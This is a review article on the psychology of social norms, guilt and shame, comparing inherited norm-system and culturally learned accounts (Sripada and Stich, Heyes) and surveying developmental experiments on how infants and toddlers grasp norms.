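# Social norm learning, guilt and shame: does human moral psychology have dedicated machinery for them?

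## Norms, guilt, shame and what "dedicated machinery" means

A social norm is a group's rule about what its members must, may or must not do. Members uphold it by approving or disapproving of one another's behaviour, whether or not a law backs it. Every known society has such rules. Children pick up the local ones early, adults often follow them even when they couldn't be caught breaking them, and people who break them tend to feel guilt or shame. Psychologists, philosophers and anthropologists disagree about what in the mind makes this possible. Some think humans have mechanisms specialised for norms, as they do for vision. Others think general-purpose learning, reasoning and emotion are enough, with culture supplying the rules.

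### Four abilities

Suppose a woman starts work at a small firm with an unwritten rule that whoever empties the coffee pot makes the next one. In her first week she takes the last cup and walks off. A colleague looks at the pot, looks at her, sighs and refills it. She works out what has happened, feels bad all morning, apologises, and makes the coffee herself the next day. A month later, she sighs at a newer employee who has left the pot empty.

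A person can learn a rule that nobody stated, come to want to follow it, feel guilt or shame over breaking it, and react when someone else breaks it. People can have some of these four abilities without the others. A con man can learn a group's norms very well without wanting to follow them for their own sake, and many people agonize over their own lapses but never mention anyone else's. One mechanism might serve all four abilities, or each might have its own, so evidence about how people learn norms is only weak evidence about guilt.

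The norms discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) range from rules about theft and broken promises to rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation. The sanctions vary as much. A sanction is any response that rewards compliance or penalises a violation, such as a frown, a correction, gossip, exclusion from the group or a beating.

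A descriptive norm is what most people do, and a prescriptive norm is what people expect one another to do. Most of the woman's colleagues may eat lunch at one o'clock, but nobody minds if she eats at noon. The lunch habit and the coffee rule look alike to an observer until someone departs from them and others react or don't. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2024), in *Normativity*, list four marks of a norm in the strict sense. It sets a standard of correctness that does not depend on anyone's passing preference. It is binding, though people can defy it. It applies to anyone in the same position, including oneself. It usually holds only in certain contexts, so a punch that is acceptable in a boxing ring is unacceptable in the street.

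The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks it is troublesome to define norms using the word "rule". In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023), she points out that the clearest examples of rules are sentences, and that it is an open question whether a person who keeps a polite distance in a queue has anything like a sentence in their head. She prefers to start from people's behaviour, namely complying, enforcing and commenting. Her worry is a good one, but "rule" can still describe what a group upholds, as long as nobody takes the word as a finding about how the mind stores norms.

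A person has an intrinsic motivation to follow a norm when she follows it as an end in itself. An instrumental motive aims at some further goal, such as gaining a reward, keeping a good reputation or avoiding trouble, and it should disappear when that goal does. Other motives can outweigh an intrinsic one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a diner who feels motivated to follow a norm of tipping 20% but leaves no tip. Internalisation is the process by which a person comes to follow a group's norm for its own sake.

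The definition of a norm can settle the argument unnoticed. In *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, a chapter that first appeared in 2006 and still frames the debate, the philosophers Sripada and Stich (2012) include intrinsic motivation in their working account of a norm. Read strictly, that account excludes rules that people follow only for fear of gossip. The broader definition includes such rules and leaves how much compliance is intrinsically motivated as a question for experiments.

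Guilt is an unpleasant feeling about something one has done, typically with an urge to confess, apologise or make repairs. Shame is an unpleasant feeling about how one appears or what one is, typically with an urge to hide or appease. The woman who apologises and makes the coffee is acting as guilty people do. If she had started avoiding the kitchen because she thought everyone there saw her as a slob, that would look more like shame. The same slip can cause both. Neither emotion clearly requires a norm, since people feel guilty about hurting a friend by accident and ashamed of being poor. Heyes notes that even researchers who believe in an inherited norm system have not gone so far as to claim that there are emotions specific to norms.

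### What counts as a module

Modern talk of mental "modules" goes back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose 1983 book listed nine features of such systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) describes them. A Fodor module handles a narrow range of inputs. It is fast, which for Fodor meant half a second or less. It is also automatic. A native speaker, for example, cannot hear English as mere noise. Its intermediate steps are hidden from consciousness, and its outputs are fairly simple. It has its own neural circuitry, breaks down in characteristic ways, and develops on a regular schedule from inherited information.

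The remaining feature, encapsulation, mattered most to Fodor. An encapsulated mechanism cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind. The classic demonstration is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length have arrowheads pointing in opposite directions. One line still looks longer even after the viewer has measured both. Fodor required a module to have most of the nine features to an appreciable degree, but not all of them.

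Judging whether somebody has broken a norm is a poor candidate for a module of this kind, because anything a person knows might turn out to be relevant. The colleague would have had no reason to sigh if the machine had broken down or a fire alarm had called the newcomer away, and anyone who applies the coffee rule easily takes such facts into account. Fodor himself denied on much the same grounds that reasoning and belief were modular.

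Emotions are harder to classify. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, discuss an experiment in which people were reluctant to eat fudge shaped like faeces, although they knew it was fudge. Knowing this did not stop their disgust. Guilt would be encapsulated in the same way if it persisted after a person learned that she had broken no rule and hurt nobody.

Fodor's standard is so strict that even vision may not meet it. How strongly people see the Müller-Lyer illusion varies with age and culture, and some Kalahari hunter-gatherers barely see it. The patch of cortex that researchers once thought responded only to faces also responds to cars and birds.

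Evolutionary psychologists define modules more loosely than Fodor does. For Barrett and Kurzban, a module is a mechanism specialised for some function, and whether it is fast, automatic or encapsulated depends on that function. An internet search engine, for example, can draw on the whole web but is still specialised. A system can therefore lack one or more of Fodor's features without being general-purpose. This answers the most obvious objection to a norm module, that judgements about norms are too flexible to come from one.

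The drawback of the looser notion is that almost any working part of the mind qualifies as a module. Barrett and Kurzban more or less accept this. They think it is unhelpful to ask whether something is a module, and would rather ask what information a mechanism takes in and what it does with it. By "function" they mean evolved function, so when they call a mechanism a "module" they are claiming both that it is specialised and that natural selection shaped it for that function. For norms, it is better to keep those two claims separate.

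Domain-specificity alone, which means working on only one kind of content, is a weaker requirement. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains it through older theories of mental faculties. A single faculty of judgement that deals with politics, geology and music is domain-general, whereas the separate faculties for music and mathematics that Franz Joseph Gall proposed at the end of the eighteenth century are domain-specific.

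The claim worth testing about norms is that some mechanism handles information about what people must or must not do, but not about where the food is or whether it will rain. This claim is fairly modest, since such a mechanism could be slow and partly conscious, and could draw on any kind of background knowledge.

### Reading: specialised and learned

A specialised mechanism need not be innate, although innateness is on Fodor's list. Here "innate" means developing mainly from genetically inherited information rather than from learning. Reading is an example. Writing is only about five thousand years old, and for most of that time few people could read, so natural selection has had little chance to build a mechanism for reading. Yet every literate adult has a small region in the left side of the visual cortex, the visual word form area, that responds to written words, and it sits in the same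 place whatever the writing system.

In *The emergence of the visual word form*, Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018) watched this region appear by scanning ten six-year-olds six or seven times, starting before their first year of school. During the scans, the children looked at words, numbers, tools, houses, faces and bodies, and pressed a button whenever a cartoon character appeared. In the first two sessions, before or just as school began, words produced no special response. About four months after the start of school, a distinct word area had appeared in cortex that had previously shown a weak preference for tools. The sample was small, but scanning the same children repeatedly showed changes within each child, which comparing readers with non-readers cannot show.

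Damage to this region can cause pure alexia, in which a person loses the ability to read but can still write, spell and speak. The neurologist Jules Déjerine identified the condition in 1892. *An Eye Movement Study on the Role of the Visual Field Defect* (2014) describes patients who often cannot recognise words they wrote a few minutes earlier.

Marchive, Angelini and colleagues (2025), in *Intracerebral Electrical Stimulation of the Left Occipito-Temporal Cortex Induces Pure Alexia*, produced pure alexia for seconds at a time in a 38-year-old woman who had electrodes in her brain to investigate her epilepsy. When they passed a small current through one site, her accuracy at reading single words fell from 96.3% to 58%. "I can read the letters, but I can't make out the word," she said. She could still read numbers, name objects and write to dictation, and stimulation at eleven other sites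 in the same part of the brain did not impair her word reading. The impairment was not entirely limited to words, since she also failed at single letters when they were flashed quickly. This is only one patient, and the researchers call the case rare, but it is consistent with more than a century of observations of people with brain injuries.

So reading has a narrow domain, a regular place in the brain and a characteristic way of breaking down, yet children have to learn it. According to *Functional Connectivity Fingerprints of Emerging Reading Skill* (2026), this region responds no more to letters than to faces or objects in people who never learned to read, but there is also evidence that "presets" in the brain help determine where such specialised regions emerge. Genes may therefore determine where the region forms, while schooling makes it specialise in words.

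### Four possibilities, and what would tell them apart

If specialisation and inheritance are separate questions, there are four possible answers for any one component of norm psychology.

| | Develops mainly from inherited information | Built mainly by learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Specialised for norms** | An inherited norm system, as Sripada and Stich propose | A mechanism that upbringing assembles, as schooling does for reading; Heyes calls this a "cognitive gadget" |
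| **General-purpose** | Basic learning, memory and emotion, which do many other jobs | Habits of reasoning that people acquire from others and can turn on any subject |

A theory can occupy more than one cell. Heyes's theory, for instance, combines inherited general-purpose learning with a culturally built mechanism for explicit thought about rules. Four kinds of evidence recur in the debate, and each distinguishes between fewer of these possibilities than people tend to think.

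If children grasp norms by the age of three, acquired habits of general reasoning are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because three-year-olds have had little time to build them. But age alone is a weak guide to which of the other explanations is right, because general learning mechanisms operate from birth and three years is ample time for a specialised skill to form. The children in the reading study developed a word area after about four months of school. In that study, Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues found that days spent at school predicted reading speed and age did not, as one would expect of a learned skill. An inherited norm system should follow its own timetable more closely, even among children who get very different amounts of correction and instruction.

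Sripada and Stich give weight to the fact that norms exist in all human societies, including isolated hunter-gatherer groups, with no sign that they spread from a single recent origin. Inherited mechanisms specialised for norms would help to explain this, but so would general-purpose learning, since all humans have it and all live in groups that need some order. A learned mechanism or habit of reasoning could also be universal if every society had reason to pass it on. Every known society uses fire, for example, but few people infer that humans have a specialised mechanism for using it. Universality is mainly evidence against machinery that depends on a local tradition, as reading does.

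Selective impairment is better evidence, but only about whether a mechanism is specialized. If an injury destroyed someone's grasp of norms but spared her performance on equally difficult tasks of memory, language and reasoning, a purely general-purpose account would be hard to defend. The tasks must be equally difficult because damage to a general ability shows first in the tasks that demand the most of it. Such a deficit would not show whether the lost mechanism was inherited or learned, since pure alexia selectively impairs reading, which is learned. A deficit dating from childhood would not settle this either, because developmental dyslexia appears in childhood and also affects reading.

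Differences between cultures' rules can't distinguish between the four possibilities, because all four allow for children learning the local rules. The Semai of the Malaysian rain forest forbid hitting and even insults, while the Yanomamö of South America allow violence as a way of settling conflicts and admire displays of bravado in a fight. Variation in the machinery itself would be more informative. For example, a society whose members obeyed rules under threat but never came to follow them for their own sake would count against the idea that intrinsic motivation belongs to an inherited norm system. A defender of inheritance could still reply that an inherited mechanism can have settings that experience fixes, as linguists who believe in an innate capacity for language say about differences between languages.

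## Two accounts of the machinery: an inherited norm system and a culturally learned one

The fullest proposal for an inherited norm system is still Sripada and Stich's, published in 2006. Heyes, their leading critic, knows of no other attempt to specify the mechanisms. Sripada and Stich's diagram of boxes and arrows has two main parts. An acquisition mechanism learns the group's norms, and an execution mechanism stores them and moves people to act on them. Sripada and Stich take both mechanisms to be innate and specialised for norms, while the norms themselves come from the surrounding culture.

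### One norm, box by box

Suppose a four-year-old girl moves to a fishing village where nobody steps over a net lying on the ground. People walk round it, however far it stretches. On her second day she sees a boy hop over a net, and an old man shouts at him.

The acquisition mechanism first has to detect from people's behaviour, such as the shout, that a norm is in force. It then has to infer what the norm is, and a single shout isn't enough to determine that. The man might object to anyone stepping over a net, to anyone stepping over fishing gear, or only to children doing so. A few more incidents would show which. Sripada and Stich think the mechanism starts early in childhood and runs automatically, so the girl never decides to look for norms and couldn't stop if she tried. The mechanism may gradually shut down at some point after adolescence.

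The rule then enters what they call the norm database, inside the execution mechanism. Kelly and Stich (2008), in *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality*, explain that an entry can include whom the rule applies to, how serious a violation is and what punishment fits it. The girl follows other rules, such as keeping her fingers away from the stove, out of prudence, and these never enter the database. A rule in the database automatically motivates her to comply and to punish violators. She walks round a net even on an empty beach, and when her cousin steps over one, she gets angry with him, although the net isn't hers and nobody has taught her to mind. The diagram also includes a capacity for reasoning about rules, which she would need to decide whether the rule covers a net bundled up in a doorway.

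Her anger comes from the emotion system, which is a separate component. Sripada and Stich had several kinds of evidence for linking this system to punishment. In a large cross-cultural survey, people rated unfairness and immorality as the strongest triggers of anger. Sulpiride, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, reduced both anger and people's willingness to punish unfairness. Emotion can also affect judgement. Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust at the word "take" or "often", and these people then judged wrongdoing more harshly in stories that contained the word. A significant number of them also found fault with blameless behaviour.

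Sripada and Stich had nothing comparable for compliance. They were tempted to think that emotions help make people comply, but found no persuasive evidence. Their diagram therefore includes the girl's anger at her cousin but not the guilt she might feel after stepping over a net herself. To cover guilt, the model would need a link from noticing one's own violation to an unpleasant feeling, and another from that feeling to confession or repair. These links are compatible with the model, but Sripada and Stich did not work them out.

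At twenty, the girl may decide that the net rule is a superstition. Sripada and Stich suspect that conscious moral beliefs are separate from the norm database, an idea they call "two sets of books". If they are right, she could sincerely say that stepping over nets is harmless and still wince when someone does it. They admit that the evidence for this is thin. Such a separation would make their theory harder to test, because what people say about a norm would be a poor guide to what is in the database.

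### What the model leaves open

Sripada and Stich doubt that children learn norms only by watching people punish violators, because children acquire some norms before they have seen anybody break them. The psychologist James Blair proposed that the cue is a sad face. When a child does something and a caregiver looks sad, the child comes to treat the action as wrong. The philosopher Shaun Nichols argued that sad faces are neither necessary nor sufficient for this, and Sripada and Stich found his argument convincing. They thought speech was a more promising cue. Carolyn Pope Edwards had studied records of children's everyday transgressions among Luo speakers in Kenya and in a classroom of American toddlers, and found that people often gave the children explicit instructions, commands and threats. This slightly weakens the case for the model, because children have less need for a special device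 to infer norms when people spell them out.

How the mind stores a norm is also an open question. The girl might store something like a sentence, or she might store a cluster of remembered examples and judge a new action by how closely it resembles them. If she stores examples, her verdict would depend on which ones were active at the time, which could explain why people judge the same case differently on different days. Storing norms as examples would also explain why communities teach morals through parables.

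Finally, Sripada and Stich ask how selective the acquisition mechanism is. They start from what they call the "Pac-Man thesis", that a child acquires all the norms around her and no others. The thesis would be false if some norms were innate. But innate norms should appear in every society, and even the ban on sex within the nuclear family has had exceptions, such as open brother-sister marriage in Roman Egypt. The thesis would also be false if children could learn only norms from an inherited set of possible norms, much as Noam Chomsky has argued that they can learn only certain grammars.

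Two weaker biases seem more plausible. Children may copy prestigious people or the majority, and some norms may be easier to notice, remember or like than others. Nichols found that sixteenth-century etiquette rules from northern Europe were more likely to survive into modern manners if breaking them was disgusting. Sripada and Stich suspect that such small biases, adding up over generations, explain much of the pattern of norms across cultures. But the same biases could affect the spread of recipes or ghost stories, so they are weak evidence for a system specialised for norms.

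### Heyes's objections

The argument for innateness is that norms exist in every society and govern important matters, children grasp them early, and people follow and enforce them as ends in themselves. Sripada and Stich found it hard to see how to explain these facts without innate mechanisms. Heyes replies that each fact has other explanations.

General-purpose learning is universal too, so societies could have arrived at norms independently. Nobody thinks they all arrived at identical norms, a coincidence that would be hard to believe. Norms also matter more in some places than in others. Researchers class India and Japan as "tight" cultures, with many strict norms and little tolerance of deviance, and the Netherlands and Ukraine as "loose" ones. Heyes grants that an innate norm system could produce this variation. She argues that comparing cultures reveals little about the mechanisms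 in people's heads.

Norms about sex, food and status affect how many children people have, so natural selection could have shaped the psychology behind norms. But it may have produced only what Heyes calls "Small Ordinary" changes, such as a stronger liking for approval, rather than a "Big Special" mechanism devoted to norms.

Early onset would support innateness if children knew more about norms than they could have learned by that age. Sripada and Stich came closest to arguing this when they observed that nobody teaches children to resent people who break norms. Heyes answers that adults teach children a great deal unintentionally, through emotional reactions and casual remarks. For example, when Western parents talk through a picture book with their children, they cite fairness more often as a reason to help members of one's own group than as a reason to help outsiders.

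Heyes argues that ordinary learning can produce intrinsic motivation. She also offers other explanations of why people pay to punish strangers in laboratory games. People may wrongly expect to meet the strangers again, or they may carry over a habit that has served them well elsewhere.

These objections weaken the inference to innateness but don't show that the model is false. Heyes's more direct evidence against the model is that people mix up what is common with what is right. In one experiment, adults learned about a fictional hunting tool called a "stagnar" by seeing many examples, each with a note on how good it was for hunting. Their idea of a normal stagnar combined the average length with the ideal length. Heyes argues that if a dedicated mechanism took in only information about what people require, frequency shouldn't affect judgements about what is right.

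A defender could reply that a good norm-learning mechanism would use the frequency of a behavior as evidence about norms, because people mostly do what their group requires. Heyes considers a similar reply, that such mistakes were once adaptive, and calls it a fudge unless somebody can specify the conditions in which they were adaptive.

### The poverty-wealth test

Heyes wants a test that could support either account, and she bases it on Chomsky's argument that children know more grammar than they could have learned from the speech around them. Under her "poverty-wealth" scheme, researchers check whether a child's environment contains enough usable information for the child to learn the ability in question. If it contains too little, the ability must depend on inherited information. If it contains enough, that is a sign of learning, and researchers can then ask what kind. The ability probably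 comes from ordinary learning if it varies with things that many animals could pick up, such as how often an action brings a reward, and from culture if it varies with what other people know and pass on, for instance in conversation.

Everyone agrees that the girl learns the net rule from the village. The test is whether experience could also have taught her the more basic tendency to treat certain regularities as binding and to mind when others break them.

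Heyes finds signs that people get enough relevant experience to learn how to think consciously about norms. In Western samples, children use more modal verbs, such as "must" and "should", if their parents do. Among 10- to 15-year-olds, the quality of their conversations with parents and friends about moral questions predicts how their moral reasoning develops. Between the ages of 5 and 86, scores on Lawrence Kohlberg's tests of moral reasoning rise steadily with years of schooling. These are correlations, though, and parents who talk a lot about right and wrong also pass on their genes, which could explain some of the similarity between them and their children. Scores on Kohlberg's tests also depend on how well people justify their answers, a skill that schools teach and that people can lack even when they know a rule is binding.

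The test also cannot rule out an inherited mechanism that makes learning easier, even if the environment contains enough information for children to learn the ability without one. To show that learning is responsible, researchers need to change what children experience and see whether the ability changes too.

### The gadget model

Heyes starts by dividing normative behaviour into three kinds. In compliance, people do what their group approves of and avoid what it forbids. In enforcement, they react well to approved behaviour in others and badly to forbidden behaviour. In commentary, they talk about what people ought to do. She thinks small children comply and enforce using only implicit processes, which are fast, automatic and mostly unconscious. Humans inherit these processes, which are not specific to norms, and share them with many other animals.

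In the fishing village, adults smile at the girl when she walks round a net. After enough repetitions, she associates the detour with approval, so it feels good in itself and she keeps making it when nobody is there to approve. Heyes counts this as intrinsic motivation. Enforcement can be even simpler. People and other animals tend to like what is familiar and dislike what is unexpected. When her cousin steps over a net, the girl finds it unpleasant and gets cross with him. This discourages him, even though she isn't thinking of a rule or trying to teach him one.

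Explicit processes, which are slower and conscious, become more important in middle childhood. The girl begins to understand that people expect her to walk round nets, and to think about what they allow, require and forbid. According to Heyes, children build this way of thinking from more general abilities for reasoning and understanding other minds, mainly by talking with adults and peers. Groups that thought about norms in useful ways passed their methods on to more people. The result is the cognitive gadget for norms, which makes commentary possible. Through commentary, the next generation learns both the norms and how to think about them. In Heyes's view, the gadget also turns vaguely bad feelings into guilt and shame.

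Genes still matter in this account. Evolution gave humans better memories, an early interest in faces and voices, and greater sensitivity to social rewards, all of which help children learn from others about everything.

The gadget should also differ between cultures. On Nguna Island in Vanuatu, 38% of 12- to 14-year-olds failed a standard test of whether they understood that someone could hold a false belief. American children typically pass this test at four or five. Heyes infers that people in some societies rely less on ideas about what individuals think and more on rules about how to behave in a given situation.

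People often condemn an action instantly and cannot explain why, even when the usual reasons for condemning it do not apply. Sripada and Stich could attribute such a reaction to the norm database. Heyes can attribute it to lessons that no longer require conscious thought, because explicit thinking about norms can become automatic with practice, as driving does. These reactions therefore do little to decide between the two accounts.

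Critics of cognitive gadgets argue that evolution would have made them innate. If every child has to learn to think about norms, any mutation that made the learning easier should spread, until there was little left to learn. Heyes answers that such a mutation would bring little advantage if children already learned easily and reliably. She also cites research on the fear of snakes, long a favourite example of a specially evolved form of learning. Snakes attract attention more readily than flowers do, but a learned fear of snakes fades at the same rate as a learned fear of something harmless. Evolution seems to have changed what people notice but not how they learn. The snake research is a useful precedent, but norm learning may have had a different history.

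### The commentaries and Heyes's response

Heyes's article drew a set of commentaries, which she answered in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* (2022). The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubted that the gadget is specialised, since people may think about norms the same way they think about any other subject. Heyes concedes that he may be right, and that her theory would then lose its norm-specific part. Her hunch that he is wrong comes partly from evidence that people reason about permission and obligation using special learned rules, such as the rule that a person must meet a certain condition before doing a certain thing. But she admits that this is still disputed, and that most of the research has tested Western people on a single logic puzzle.

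Joshua Knobe, who has studied how people blend what is usual with what is right, suggested that people may have one kind of mental representation for both. Heyes is open to this. If so, children learn from their culture how to distinguish the two.

Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy instead trace norms to shared intentionality, an inherited and specifically human capacity to pursue goals and hold attitudes jointly, as a "we". This capacity would make norms possible without being specialised for them. Heyes admires their experiments but complains that supporters of this theory usually test whether its predictions come true, but rarely whether a simpler theory would predict the same results.

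Vogel and Lockwood found that the same learning procedure can guide social and non-social learning, even though partly different brain areas carry it out. Heyes accepts this and explains that when she calls early norm learning general-purpose, she means the procedure, not the brain areas involved. Brain scans showing that norm learning uses separate areas would therefore not refute her claim.

Jonathan Birch and Jordan Theriault thought she had said too little about feelings, such as the sense of being under an obligation. She agrees, but doubts that this feeling can define the subject. She suspects that her own sense of obligation is just a general discomfort at being torn, like the one she has when she can't decide whether to switch queues in a supermarket.

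### Is there a single norm system?

Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, doubt that a single set of mechanisms underlies norms. They propose starting with a normative regularity, "a socially maintained pattern of behavioral conformity within a community", and leaving open what produces it. On a ski hill, for example, most people stay on the marked runs. There is a norm against leaving them, and the ski patrol scolds people who do. But the runs are also well groomed and lead to the lift and the car park, so a skier who has never heard of the norm will usually stay on them too.

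They argue that norms in general have this kind of mixed support. People learn some norms by instruction, some by working out what those around them think, some by copying the majority, and some by finding out what others reward or punish. Someone who punishes a queue-jumper may want to take revenge, gain a good reputation, teach him a lesson, or do all three. Some communities prefer reconciliation. In the Navajo peacemaking tradition, people respond to a violation by trying to educate the offender and bring him back into the community.

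In their commentary on Heyes, Westra and Andrews also argued that her categories of behaviour still depend on rules, because it is hard to say what compliance is other than following a rule. Heyes replied that compliance is the part of a person's behaviour that other group members maintain through their reactions.

Westra and Andrews define a normative regularity very broadly. They accept that the marching of Mormon crickets counts, though the crickets move in swarms of millions because each one is chasing the cricket in front, to eat it, and fleeing the one behind. With a definition this broad, Westra and Andrews were almost bound to find many different mechanisms. Sripada and Stich could agree with much of their account, since Sripada and Stich already allow that people follow many rules for reasons that have nothing to do with the norm system.

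The main disagreement is about whether any of the mechanisms form a system. Under what Westra and Andrews call weak pluralism, the mechanisms are varied but share an evolved function and exchange information as a system. They favour strong pluralism, under which the mechanisms have no common function and little integration. They acknowledge that this view makes few general predictions, which makes it hard to refute except by finding an integrated system.

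### Is morality separate from other norms?

If there is specialised machinery, it might be for something narrower than norms. Since the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his followers have argued that people treat moral rules, such as the rule against hitting, differently from conventional ones, such as the rule against talking in class without permission. In their experiments they ask people a standard set of questions about violations, and they report that the answers fall into two patterns.

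| Question about the violation | Moral pattern | Conventional pattern |
|---|---|---|
| How serious is it? | Usually more serious | Usually less serious |
| Would it be all right if an authority allowed it? | No | Yes |
| Is it wrong in other places too? | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Why is it wrong? | It involves harm, injustice or a violation of rights | There is a local rule, or the group runs more smoothly with one |

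Researchers have reported these patterns in more than sixty papers, in many countries and in children as young as three and a half. Kelly and Stich sketch, and then argue against, an explanation in which the mind has two separate stores of rules. One would contain rules about harm, justice and rights, the other would contain all other social rules, and each would come with its own information about how to answer the questions. If Sripada and Stich are right, a single database can hold rules about violence, food and burial. People should feel bound by any rule in it whatever an authority thinks, but the rules should vary in how serious they are and how widely they apply, so the answers should occur in many different combinations.

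Haidt and colleagues (1993) asked people in Brazil and the United States about acts such as privately cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Even when they agreed that nobody was harmed, poorer participants tended to say such acts were seriously wrong everywhere, whatever the authorities said. Nisan (1987) found that children in traditional Arab villages in Israel gave most of the answers typical of moral judgments when asked about mixed-sex bathing and calling a teacher by his first name.

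These results are strong evidence against the idea that only harm, injustice and violated rights produce the moral pattern. They are weaker evidence against the idea that the answers go together, because in both studies people gave most of the moral pattern together, but about unexpected things. They also don't favour an inherited norm system over a learned one, since children could learn from their elders which rules to treat as absolute.

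### Where the predictions differ

The inherited and learned accounts disagree most clearly about what would happen if researchers changed children's experience. Three-year-olds often protest when a puppet handles an object differently from an adult they have just watched. Heyes proposes making the puppet's action as familiar as the adult's, or rewarding the children beforehand for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If general learning causes the protests, familiarity should weaken them and the rewards should reverse them, so that children object when the puppet copies the adult. If children are enforcing a rule they have inferred, neither change should make much difference. A nativist could reply that children rewarded for doing the opposite have learned a different norm, so the familiarity experiment would better distinguish the two accounts.

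Children who hear unusually little talk about right and wrong would provide another test. If Heyes is right, they should follow and enforce norms much as other small children do, but be slow to distinguish what people require from what people usually do. If the norm system is inherited, they should make this distinction at about the normal age, as long as they have seen people follow and enforce norms.

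The theories also differ on whether the motive to comply with a norm and the motive to punish violators go together. In the Sripada-Stich model they should, because every rule in the database produces both. Heyes and strong pluralists can more readily expect to find one without the other. Stagnaro and colleagues (2017), whom Heyes cites, found that people who had experienced institutions that effectively punished stinginess became more generous, but no more inclined to punish others for being stingy. This would be expected if the institutions had trained a habit of giving. Sripada and Stich could accept this and reply that the participants had never acquired a norm of giving. To rule out that reply, researchers would need some sign, besides the two motives, that a norm has entered the database.

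## What young children grasp about norms, and when

Any account of norm psychology has to fit the ages at which children begin to grasp norms, but estimates of those ages depend on how researchers interpret fairly simple behaviour. When a three-year-old tells a puppet that it is playing a game wrongly, she may understand that the game ought to be played a certain way, she may simply dislike seeing something unfamiliar, or she may think the adult in the room wants her to speak up. The most useful experiments include a comparison that makes at least one of these explanations unlikely.

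### Infants

In *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, Köster and Hepach (2024) showed short cartoons to 30 eleven-month-olds in Leipzig. In one cartoon, a character knocks two balls together. A second character does the same, and the first is pleased and lets the second join in. A third character then either knocks the balls together too or throws them in the air, and walks up to the pair. The pair either welcome the third character with happy faces and cries of "hey" or scowl, growl and turn away.

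Pupils widen at surprising events. The infants' pupils widened both when the pair rejected a character who had copied them and when the pair welcomed one who hadn't. Neither the angry reaction nor the different action had this effect by itself, so the infants weren't just reacting to something new. They seem to have expected the pair to like a character who acted the same way as the pair.

That falls well short of a grasp of "ought". People often like those who resemble them, and an infant could expect this without thinking that the third character had done anything wrong. Köster and Hepach discuss this possibility but favour the view that infants implicitly understand norms.

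The evidence is also rather thin. The result was statistically significant (p = 0.019), but each infant provided usable pupil data for only about ten of the 24 cartoons on average. The researchers had also predicted that infants would look longer at the surprising endings, but they didn't. A control used objects that moved by themselves to test whether infants simply expect people to be pleased when events repeat. It found no such effect, but with only 19 infants and one trial of each kind, it could easily have missed one.

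A better-known line of research tests whether infants prefer those who help others. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants preferred a character who helped another up a hill to one who got in its way. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone repeated the experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), and 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper, the number expected by chance. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), a much larger replication by the ManyBabies network of infant laboratories, included 567 infants from 37 laboratories. About 49% of those who saw the helping scenes chose the helper.

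Hamlin's group has since had more success with a different scene, in which one puppet returns a lost ball and another takes it away. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, showed infants such scenes over video calls, and the infants looked more at the helper. But when a puppet acted out of character in one of five scenes, the results were mixed if that scene came last, and infants showed no sign of a preference if it came first. Woo and colleagues point out that meta-analyses find an overall preference for helpers even when they include the failed replications.

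Infants may well prefer helpers in some situations, but the hill experiment is no longer good evidence that they do. Even a reliable preference would be weak evidence that infants understand norms, because an infant can like a helpful puppet without thinking that puppets are obliged to help.

### Protest at two and three

In *Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2019), an adult taught eighteen-month-olds a simple game-like action. The toddlers sometimes corrected a new partner who did something different. The researchers thought the toddlers had expectations about how "we" do things together, and that the idea of a rule that applies to everyone came later.

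The standard test of that later idea comes from *The Sources of Normativity* (Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello, 2008). An adult showed children a new game called "daxing", in which the player pushes a block across a board with a wooden bat until it falls into a gutter. She also tilted the board so that the block slid into the gutter, and treated this as a mistake. A puppet called Max then said he would dax, but tilted the board instead. In the control condition, the adult had presented the two actions as equally acceptable and named neither, and Max said only that he was going to show the child something.

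The study tested 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds. Both groups objected more often when tilting was a mistake. Many three-year-olds used the language of rules, as in "It does not go like this!", while the two-year-olds objected mostly with orders such as "Take the stick!"

The second study makes it much less likely that these results come partly from a preference for the familiar, which was possible in the first study because the adult had named one action and treated the other as a blunder. Every child first used some blocks for building and then learned a game with them. Max always built with the blocks, but he had just said either that he would play the game or that he would rather build. Children in both conditions had the same experience of the two activities, yet three-year-olds protested much more when Max had said he would play the game. Two-year-olds showed a similar but weaker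 pattern with a simpler game, and again used hardly any language about rules.

The wish to please an adult doesn't easily explain the difference either, because the adult was there in both conditions. But shyness probably affected how many children spoke up, since those who had corrected Max's clumsy mistakes in a warm-up also tended to correct him in the games. A child who said nothing may still have noticed the mistake.

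Another explanation is harder to exclude. Max said he was going to dax and then did something else, so the children may have thought he didn't know how and wanted to help him do it. If so, they understood that there is a right way to dax, but they weren't necessarily holding Max to a rule. *Young children's protest* (Brandl, Esken and colleagues, 2015) examines how much this method can reveal about early normative understanding. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* raises a related objection, that rules defining a game are not social norms. Someone who jumps a queue is still queuing, though badly, but moving a chess bishop like a rook isn't playing chess properly. Daxing may therefore show that children understand how an activity is defined before they understand what people owe one another.

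Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, removed the game, the name and the teaching. In their second experiment, 48 three-year-olds saw a woman pull junk from a rubbish bag, laugh at it and do something odd with it, such as pushing a damaged snail shell along with a piece of wood. She did this only once with each set of objects. For some children she acted on purpose and for their benefit, for others she acted on purpose while apparently ignoring them, and for the rest she acted by accident. A puppet then got much the same result by a different method. The first experiment, with another 48 children, was similar, but the woman took the objects from her own bag and some looked like real tools.

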